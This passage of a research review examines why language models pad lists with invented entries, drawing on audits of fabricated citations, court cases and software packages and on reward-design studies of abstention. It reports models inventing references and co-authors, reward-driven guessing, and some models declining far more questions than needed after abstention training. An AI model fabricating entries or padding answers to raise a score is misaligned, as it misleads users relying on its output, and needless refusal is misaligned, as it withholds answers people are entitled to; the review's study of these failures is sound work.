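| 11 or more | 10.0 | 7.0 | 30% |

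The models named too many people for papers with one author and too few for papers with the most authors. A learned list length would produce this pattern, but the models may also have copied the length of the example answers in the prompt. For single-author papers, they gave an average of 2.5 names, of which only 0.2 were right, so they usually did not know the author, and few of these lists can have been a correct name followed by padding.

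Names later in an author list were also less reliable. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, 34.2% of the names it put first were false, compared with 75.5% of those it put tenth.

Models more often follow correct names with invented ones when they do know the paper. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the author list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors.

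One explanation is that training text names a paper's first author far more often than its co-authors. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that texts rarely name co-authors outside reference lists, and that an article may mention only "Smith et al." In its small sample of partly correct references, co-authors were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The model therefore has a gap in recall after the first name, where it predicts more names.

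### Three audits of models

Three audits from 2026 measured how often models invent references when they answer from memory. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser) asked ten smaller commercial models for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI.

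| | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | exactly 10, 20 or 30 references | at least eight papers, or five from a supplied list | one missing reference |
| Answers checked | 331,809 references | 69,557 references | 24,518 responses |
| What counts as false | no real title is at least 90% similar | low combined score for title, authors and year | no real paper has a matching title |
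| Lowest rate | 14.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Highest rate | 94.9% (Hunyuan-A13B) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 98.4% (Ministral 3B) |
| Overall rate | 50.3% | 41.7% | 55.4% |

Newer models do better, but they are still unreliable. Across the five models in the 2026 biomedical study, 35.3% of responses were invented and 31.8% were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct responses, at 54.6%.

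These audits provide little information about wrong-kind items, because a real paper on the wrong subject would pass all three checks. Topaz and colleagues say they did not assess whether a paper supported the passage that cited it. The share of references that don't belong in the list must therefore be higher than the share of invented ones.

### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from the matching rule. Naser gave each reference a score from 0 to 100, with each component also on that scale:

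score = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match

The headline rates count any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. A citation with the exact title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes, while one with the exact title, half the author credit and the wrong year scores 70 and fails, although the paper exists. Xu and colleagues would accept both because they check only the title.

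Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references from this range and judged 71 of them genuine. So more than half of the references counted as hallucinated were probably real papers with wrong or incomplete details. Only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to a real publication. Lowering the threshold to 65 changes the range of hallucination rates across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

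Two models appear in all three audits, which shows how much the result depends on the test.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 | Topaz and colleagues, no verifiable reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% | 63.5% |

The last column is broader than the others because it includes refusals and real papers without a working identifier. The biomedical task was also unusual because, for 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers had removed was an invented one from a published paper. They chose these passages to see whether the same text would lead models to invent references again, and suitable papers may be hard to find for such passages.

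The rate of invented references also varies by subject. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the average rate ranged from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall, ranged from 2.6% for computer vision to 52.5% for a miscellaneous category. Naser found the lowest rate for AI and language processing (26.6%) and the highest for structural engineering (50.1%). AI researchers post much of their work online for free, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so models are probably trained on less structural engineering research.

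A prompt can also supply the material for false entries. Xu and colleagues named a representative paper in each request. When the field was artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, and manual checks showed that the model had assembled most of them from pieces of those papers.

### Does asking for more references produce more inventions?

Xu and colleagues varied the number of references they requested and found no consistent relationship between that number and the share that were invalid. If padding came from a shortage of known papers, the invalid share should rise with the number requested. For example, if a model could list only eight real papers on a topic and invented the rest, 20% of a list of ten would be invented, 60% of a list of 20, and 73% of a list of 30. The share would also rise if larger requests simply made invention more likely.

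This result counts against the simplest version of both explanations. It suggests that models mix in false references from the start, at a fairly steady rate, instead of first listing all the real ones they can produce. An open topic makes this easier because the list has no clear end, as a list of planets does after the eighth.

However, the experiment cannot show whether requesting a count has an effect, because every prompt included one. Each prompt told the model several times to give exactly the stated number, and ruled out explanations, apologies and an empty list. If this wording already makes a model fill every place when asked for ten references, asking for 30 may add little pressure. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, which did include a condition without a count, setting a minimum clearly caused padding.

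In the biomedical study, each prompt asked for only one reference, yet more than half the responses were invented. A request for one missing reference still creates a blank to fill, like a required field in a form.

Naser also had the models explain the same topics under a control prompt that told them not to cite any papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser draws the stronger conclusion that prompts induce these hallucinations and that they are not intrinsic to the models. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they would do if a prompt left the matter open, and it doesn't explain why references are false once a model has begun to write them.

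### Rare papers, recent papers and famous ones

The clearest pattern in this research is that models do worse on papers that few others cite. Zhong and colleagues measured error as the share of names that were either false or missing:

error = (false names + missing names) / (correct names + false names + missing names)

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most-cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of error by about a third, even after the researchers allowed for its field, year and number of authors. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a smaller study with 100 references, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word.

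Citation counts are a proxy for how often the training text mentions a paper. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training corpora for titles together with the first author's name and found that papers with four or fewer citations hardly appeared. This is some evidence against Kalai and Vempala's expectation that nearly every paper appears in several places, though the search could have missed papers if the capitalization or punctuation differed.

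A model may still have learned something about a rarely cited paper. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o picked the right author list from four options about 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could partly rely on which names suit the topic. The test was harder when the wrong lists were made by replacing an author with a real collaborator of the first author, but accuracy remained far above chance. Much of the failure therefore lies in producing the names, which fits the distinction between facts a model hasn't learned and facts it has learned but can't recall.

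Xu and colleagues got a much worse result when they showed models one reference at a time and asked whether it was real. Accuracy averaged 38% over 50 valid and 50 invalid references, although guessing would give 50%. The invalid ones came from published papers, so they had got past authors and reviewers. But difficulty alone should only lower accuracy to about 50%. The lower score suggests that the examples were systematically misleading or that the scoring counted unusable replies as wrong, so it is weak evidence about what models can recognise.

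There is also evidence that the model's internal state contains a warning sign before it writes any names. Using Qwen3-32B's internal state at the end of the prompt, a linear model explained 61.5% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% from the title text. Weakening this signal caused more author errors on papers that the model otherwise attributed correctly. But the prompt gave the model no way to decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have used the signal to stop.

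Models also make more errors when citing recent papers. Naser asked ten models for either the most important papers on a topic or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The error rate was 55.0% for important papers and 74.1% for recent ones, and every model did worse on the recent ones. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Some recent papers came out after the models' training data ended, and others had not had time to gather many mentions. Models may also tend to give invented references recent dates, which would raise the share of invalid references for recent years even if the models could correctly cite some real papers from those years.

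The real papers that models list tend to be famous ones. Those in Naser's audit had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, while the medians for their fields were between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% were free to read, compared with about half of all papers. Someone who wants an overview of a topic therefore gets a list that leaves out lesser-known work, and a check for invented references won't detect the omissions.

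### Better knowledge or shorter lists

A model can have a low rate of invention because it knows more papers or because it names fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the biomedical study, with inventions in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it gave, 21.3% were inventions, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined.

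A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that Opus 4.8's refusals removed many more real papers than invented ones. For every 100 responses, Opus 4.6 gave about 78 references to real papers with working identifiers, and so at most 22 inventions. Opus 4.8 gave about ten inventions and at most 38 real papers of any kind. It therefore avoided at most 12 inventions but lost about 40 real references. These figures are approximate because the models did not all answer the same passages equally often. Some of the lost references may also have been unsuitable for the passage, in which case declining was the better answer.

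The low rates for the GPT-5 models in Naser's audit raise the same question. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and GPT-5-nano 3,293, while each of the other eight models gave between 6,802 and 8,952. Naser instructed the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. A model that is confident of fewer than eight can't follow both instructions. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident.

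The two GPT-5 models may also have low error rates because most of their references came from an easier task. The error rates for important and recent papers were 55.0% and 74.1%, but the rate for all references together was 41.7%. The overall figure must therefore include an easier task, presumably the prompts that asked models to choose five papers from a supplied list. The totals suggest about 600 such prompts per model, which would yield about 3,000 references if the models followed the instructions. That is most of what the two GPT-5 models produced. If so, their overall rates reflect copying from a list more than recall.

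The audit by Xu and colleagues supports this suspicion. It required the full-size GPT-5 to supply an exact number of references, and 50.9% of them were invalid. The two audits used different topics and matching rules, but it would be surprising if a smaller version of the same model had learned the literature so much better.

Better knowledge does help in other cases. In Naser's audit, Llama 4 Maverick had an error rate of 33.5%, compared with 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, while giving only about 9% fewer references. In the biomedical study, when a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. But newer models do not always cite better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 56.8% in Naser's audit, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

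### Invented references in published papers

Authors can remove false references before they publish, so the rates for models are a poor guide to how many end up in papers. To estimate that number, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles.

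Software searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers then excluded sources that were not academic, repaired titles that the software had read wrongly, and looked up the remaining ones in Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a search because of misprints or obscure sources. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not judge individual references. They treated the earlier share as the normal rate of failure and the excess above it as invented:

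invented references ≈ references without a match − number expected from the rate before language models

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, or about 12,700 invented references in that month. The researchers estimate 146,932 for the year, assuming that the trends continued from September to December.

They consider this a lower bound, mainly because the method checks only titles. It misses invented co-authors on a real paper, and it also misses an invented title that several papers have already cited. The method could also overcount, since it attributes the whole excess to language models. But the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields, which supports that attribution.

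An earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* found far fewer invented references. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many for PubMed Central in a single month. The *Lancet* count is probably lower because the audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and many invented references may have neither. Both audits show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

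Counts at computing conferences have risen too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found 20 papers with invented references at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, first with software and then by hand. The share with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Papers from before ChatGPT also contained untraceable references, so it makes sense to subtract a baseline from these figures.

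Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 1.4 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share in which at least half had no match rose by 2.0 points on SSRN and by less than 0.2 points elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if authors copy lists in which a model has mixed real and invented papers, then check only some of the entries. Later checks miss most of the rest. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, and 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

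Invented references also favour prominent researchers. Those that credited an identifiable researcher tended to name someone who had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Both the model and the author using it contribute to this, since an author may be quicker to accept an unfamiliar title with a familiar name on it.

### Court cases and software packages

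Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted invented court cases in the same way. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. The total is therefore a minimum and can't show how common the problem is among all filings. It stood at 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. Some filings mix real and invented details much as bibliographies do. In an appeal over a Social Security claim in Arizona, the judge found that 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) looked at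 three that did not exist, and each had a case number and the initials of a real judge.

Models invent software packages much less often than they invent references. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the packages they named against the official Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were invented. In a 2024 test with the same requests, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Popular packages appear in so much code that models can probably recall them more easily than papers. But the five models had 104 invented names in common, 54 of which differed from a real package's name by a single edit. By contrast, when at least three models in Naser's audit gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Attackers can register a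 recurring false name and wait for someone to install their code. Within roughly six months, about 1% of the invented names had been registered as real packages, at least one of which contained malware. Models are far more easily misled when the user names the package. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 open models with requests that no program could satisfy. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names, but when a fictional name was spelled plausibly, they wrote code for it 94% of the time.

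## How scoring and training rewards set the length of a list

A model that gives a sixth Tati film a 40% chance of being real must either list it or stop. The better choice depends on how large the penalty is for a false entry compared with a missing one. Every benchmark and training reward sets these two penalties, which together determine the best length for the list.

### When a doubtful entry pays

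Suppose a score gives one point for each true entry and subtracts L points for each false one. An entry with item probability p then adds p − L(1 − p) points on average, while stopping adds nothing. The entry is worth listing if

p > L/(1 + L)

The cut-off is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. Scoring by recall alone amounts to L = 0, so any entry with some chance of being true is worth listing.

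F1 has no fixed penalty for a false entry. Treated as a ratio of expected values, F1 equals 2T/(k + N), where T is the expected number of true entries on the list, k is the number of entries and N is the expected number of true members. Another entry with probability p of being true adds p to T and 1 to k, which raises the ratio only if p is greater than T/(k + N), or half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved more generally that, with calibrated probabilities, the best cut-off is half the best attainable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 50%, and an entry that is more likely false than true can still raise the score.

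If eight candidates have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true members, and there are no true members outside them, the expected number of true members is 4.25.

| Score | Best number of entries | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 1 | 95% | 22% |
| One point, penalty of 3 | 3 | 88% | 62% |
| One point, penalty of 1 | 4 | 81% | 76% |
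| F1 | 5 | 73% | 86% |
| Recall alone | 8 | 53% | 100% |

The best F1 is 0.789, so the cut-off is 39.5%, and the fifth entry just passes although it is false 60% of the time. Four entries score almost as well (0.788), so the method of averaging can change which length is best. These figures use a ratio of expected values, which suits a score pooled over many lists. If a benchmark averages the F1 of each list and the candidates are independent, four entries do slightly better than five (0.785 against 0.782).

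The less a model knows, the lower its F1 cut-off. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a 10% probability, which is worth listing if nothing better is available, but not among many candidates at 50%, where the best F1 is near 2/3 and the cut-off near 1/3. A model that can't tell its candidates apart should list all of them. If the answer is one of ten equally likely films, naming one gives an average F1 of 0.10 and naming all ten gives 0.18.

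*ListQA* scores models by F1, and the best result without reasoning was GPT-5.4's 36.5%. If that were the highest F1 the model could reach, an entry with only an 18% chance of being correct would be worth listing. F1 scoring therefore allows the most padding on the subjects a model knows least about.

These cut-offs depend on accurate item probabilities. An overconfident model may assign 80% probability to entries that are true only half the time. With a penalty of 3, these entries pass the 75% cut-off but lose one point each on average.

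### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models use single-answer questions and give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A model that always guesses gets a higher score than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

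Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, from science questions to programming tasks. Nine mainly grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore expect additional hallucination tests to help little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still loses no points when the search fails.

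This argument shows which behaviour scores highest, but it doesn't show that training on such scores produces that behaviour. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that it does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model declined 32.5% of the test questions before training and none afterwards. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%.

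The effect of right-or-wrong grading on a list's length depends on what counts as right. If the list must match the true set exactly, the best list in the eight-candidate example includes every candidate with a probability above 50%. That list has four entries and, if the candidates are independent, a 12% chance of being perfect. If a list is right whenever it contains no false entry, the best list has one entry. Neither rule gives credit for a note that the list may be incomplete.

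Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target, t. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none. This penalty is the L of the earlier formula. For a target of 75%, t/(1 − t) gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2. Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on how large it is. Stating it in the instructions lets a single model, in principle, do best at every level.

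"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that established benchmarks state how confident a model should be before it answers, because a separate hallucination test is easier to ignore. The paper acknowledges that any particular confidence target is somewhat arbitrary, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories.

On a list, the target should apply to each entry. If ten independent entries are each 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance that all of them are, so a 75% target for the whole list would rule out a good answer. The same target would allow all ten entries if it applied to each one separately.

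### Whether models can follow a stated target

The proposal depends on a model's ability to adjust its behaviour to a number in the prompt. Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to train this ability by varying the target at random, but the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with it. They blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. Other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

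*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training method instead. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

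Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong.

| Penalty for an error | Advantage with the division (right / wrong) | Advantage without it (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.5 / −1.5 |
| 9 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 2.5 / −7.5 |

With the division, the target affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, and such groups were rare. In all other groups, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

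He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor leaves the cut-off unchanged.

Their method worked, though imperfectly. As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, on average across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. Multiplying these averages suggests that right answers fell from about 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers from about 26% to 10%.

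The method did worst at recalling obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model was right only 4.75% of the time when it had to answer. Its accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points. Its score was −0.107, better than the −0.213 of a model trained without penalties but worse than the zero it would have earned by declining every question. A version with 30 billion parameters did little better. On school maths problems, by contrast, neither version fell short of the targets on average. He and colleagues attribute many of the factual errors to missing knowledge, which leaves the model few questions it can answer to tell apart from those it can't. Recalling another member of a list is more like answering these factual questions than solving school maths problems, so the method may work less well for lists from memory.

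The division problem should affect a reward for lists less. Lists can differ in both their true and their false entries, so a group usually contains more than two reward values, and changing the penalty changes how the lists' rewards compare.

### What declining costs in correct answers

The experiments that trained models to decline to answer tested single answers. They suggest how a model might learn to leave a doubtful entry out of a list, but none measured the length or accuracy of a list.

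The simplest reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, so a model earns the most by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. TruthRL uses this reward. Gao and colleagues compared it with their own method, KARL, using Llama 3.1 8B and the factual questions from the earlier test.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
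| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model. The second row is a stricter comparison, because it shows how many questions the model could learn to answer when training did not encourage it to decline. Compared with that row, KARL's share of right answers was 13.6 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 27.0 points lower. For TruthRL, the drops were 21.4 and 32.2 points. The loss of right answers was greater for Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 83.0% of questions after TruthRL training and answered only 11.9% correctly.

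One reason for this excess caution is what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and refusals. Declining always earns a higher reward than the average in these groups, so the model learns to decline before it has learned which questions it can answer. In one TruthRL run with small batches, the model soon declined everything, so all its responses earned the same reward and learning stopped.

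KARL avoids this problem by treating a question as answerable if at least one response in the group is right. It penalises declining an answerable question as much as answering it wrongly, and it rewards declining only when no response is right. For half of the questions in the first stage of training, it uses the reward without penalties.

The drawback is that one lucky guess in a group makes declining score the same as a wrong answer. With groups of eight answers, a question the model gets right 10% of the time would count as answerable in 57% of groups. Applied to list entries, the same rule could teach a model to add films it can recall only occasionally.

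Training can also fail to find the best cut-off. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia, giving them 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and a fixed reward for declining. When declining earns 0.05, it is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below 5%. But a model trained this way from scratch declined 99.9% of questions. Declining takes one step and always earns a reward, while a successful search takes several steps that the model has not yet learned.

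The researchers got better results when they first trained the model on examples of successful searches and then adjusted the reward for declining. They raised the reward for questions that an earlier version of the model had usually got wrong, and lowered it if the model declined too often. Compared with training that gave no reward for declining, this method reduced right answers only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while reducing wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. That is nearly seven fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost. These agents could consult a source, so the trade-off may be less favourable when a model answers from memory.

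A model can also raise its precision by answering fewer questions. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalised confident errors more than hesitant ones and rewarded declining more when the other answers in a group were mostly wrong. The models answered from retrieved passages. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama 3 8B reached a precision of 68.7%, compared with 64.6% for TruthRL. But the published scores imply that right answers fell from 42.2% to 36.0% of all questions and wrong ones from 20.3% to 14.2%, so the model lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. Qwen2.5-7B improved more clearly, with right answers rising from 38.3% to 40.0% and wrong ones falling from 22.9% to 19.2%.

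A model also has to decline occasionally before a reward can encourage it to do so. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, studied Granite 3.3 2B, a small model that said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended maths problems. When they trained it with rewards that penalised declining less than errors, it stopped declining entirely. In another attempt, they first showed it examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After further training, it declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

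The same obstacle could arise with lists, because a model that never writes "these are the only ones I can recall" can't earn a reward for it. Such notes were rare in Barali and Paudel's test.

Small changes in the reward can have large effects too. On medical multiple-choice questions, Jha and colleagues raised Granite's reward for declining from −0.25 to 0, while still deducting one point for each error. The share of questions it declined rose from 7% to 78%, and its correct answers fell from 46.4% to 15%. The share declined by a larger model, Qwen3 4B, rose only from 6.5% to 16%. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the change in Granite's result is far too large to be chance.

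A model should lose less by stopping a list than by declining a question, because it keeps the true entries it has already written. Rewarding only outright refusal would remove that advantage.

### Rewards for several answers at once

In the training experiment closest to list-writing, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025, *A²SEARCH*) trained Qwen2.5 models to search Wikipedia and report every answer that the evidence supports. For example, a question about who owns a musician's record label has several answers if the musician recorded for several labels.

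To build the training data, the researchers had five search models answer 49,938 questions many times. Four other models then checked whether the evidence supported answers that differed from the official one. The researchers kept each answer that at least three of these models accepted, and two of the researchers agreed with 96% of a sample. Of the questions, 19% had more than one accepted answer.

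An output in the required format earned 0.1 if none of its answers was right. If at least one was right, it earned

R = 1 − α(1 − F1)

The weight α sets how much a low F1 reduces the score. A list with one right answer scores at least 1 − α, no matter how many wrong answers it contains.

Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model gives one candidate a 70% chance and three others 10% each. Listing all four guarantees the right answer but also includes three wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

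| α | Expected reward for the best candidate alone | Reward for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

With the reward parameter α at 0.2, the number of answers per question rose quickly as the model listed many candidates, which made a match more likely. With α at 0.8, the number settled at almost one. The researchers chose 0.4, which kept it moderate. The evidence and questions were the same in each run, so the reward alone determined whether the model padded its answers.

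About four in five training questions had only one accepted answer, so one answer was usually the right number to give. Training on questions with five or six answers might have produced longer lists, so the result for α = 0.8 doesn't show that a strong F1 reward always makes lists too short.

Even with the chosen weight, the 7-billion-parameter model seems to have listed too many answers on one set of questions and too few on another. It gave more than one answer to 47% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several steps of reasoning, although the researchers found evidence for alternative answers in only about 20%. That comparison is rough, because the researchers may have missed some valid alternatives. On AmbigQA, where questions have an average of 2.1 accepted answers, the model gave an average of only 1.45.

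Training with several accepted answers still helped overall. The model trained this way averaged 48.4% F1 on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with one accepted answer each.

Rewarding a whole list can also reinforce invented entries, because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a list of five real Tati films and one invented title scores above its group's average, training makes the invented title more likely along with the real ones. Lists without the invented title should score higher and correct this over many samples, but the signal is noisy. Scoring each entry separately would show more directly which one to drop.

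### Rewards for the claims in a long answer

A long factual answer resembles an open list, so precision is easier to reward than recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to optimise precision made answers shorter and less detailed.

When the reward also favors detail, a model can add true facts that have little to do with the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a detailed and accurate answer that was not relevant. In a list, the equivalent is an item of the wrong kind, such as *Soigne ton gauche*, which would earn credit if the reward only checked whether each film exists.

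A grader can measure omissions by deciding beforehand what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training. It also scores general quality and format, and penalises excessive length. For a closed list, the checklist could be the set of true members.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards. They trained an agent, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer customers' questions about a referral programme, using past replies by human operators as references. Precision was the share of the agent's claims that its retrieved evidence supported. Coverage was the share of the operator's claims that the agent's answer included. A language model judged the results.

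| Reward | Answers flagged as hallucinated | Cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified operator claims alone | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 with all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F1 with verified operator claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |

The results follow the same pattern as those for the eight candidates, although these answers are not lists. Rewarding only coverage led to many unsupported claims because they had no penalty, while rewarding only precision left more customers without what they needed.

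The researchers finally chose a reward that gives more weight to precision:

R = precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

The deployed version also included a bonus for retrieving evidence and several penalties. With the other terms held fixed, replacing F1 with this formula reduced the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%. The agent addressed slightly more customers' needs and gave slightly fewer text answers. On the eight candidates, the formula is highest at four entries and F1 is highest at five.

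Human reviewers identified recurring errors, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. Penalising these errors, and any failure to address the customer's need, also lowered the flagged share, to 8.1%. The penalties raised the share of cases with a text answer from 78.2% to 89.3%, so the agent did not become more accurate by answering less often.

Stoianov and colleagues could verify only 74.8% of the operators' 8,680 claims from sources available to the agent, partly because the operators could see customer records that the agent could not. Rewarding the agent for repeating the other claims would teach it to state things it cannot know. Training a model on lists written by people who know more than it does has the same effect.

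A reward for lists could therefore measure recall only over members that the model can find in a source or name in at least some of its samples. That would reduce the pressure to guess the rest, but it could also make the model list too few members. In the customer-support test, limiting the F1 reward to verified claims reduced the share of flagged answers by 6.6 percentage points, but the share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need also fell by 4.3 points.

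## Changes to decoding, prompting and checking

People who can't retrain a model can still change how they prompt it, how the software picks tokens and what they do with the finished list. Telling the model that fewer items are fine, or allowing "N/A", reduces padding but can make it leave out true members. Asking again after a short list adds padding. Lowering the temperature reduces false entries but adds repeats. Most other remedies check each entry and remove the doubtful ones.

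### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a model lists ten films, six of them true entries, and a checker keeps 90% of true entries and 20% of false ones. On average, 5.4 true entries and 0.8 false ones remain. Precision rises from 60% to 87% (5.4/6.2), but the list loses a tenth of its true entries.

The same checker does much less good on a list that was accurate to begin with.

| True entries among the ten | Precision before | Precision after | False entries removed | True entries removed |
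|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 6.4 | 0.2 |
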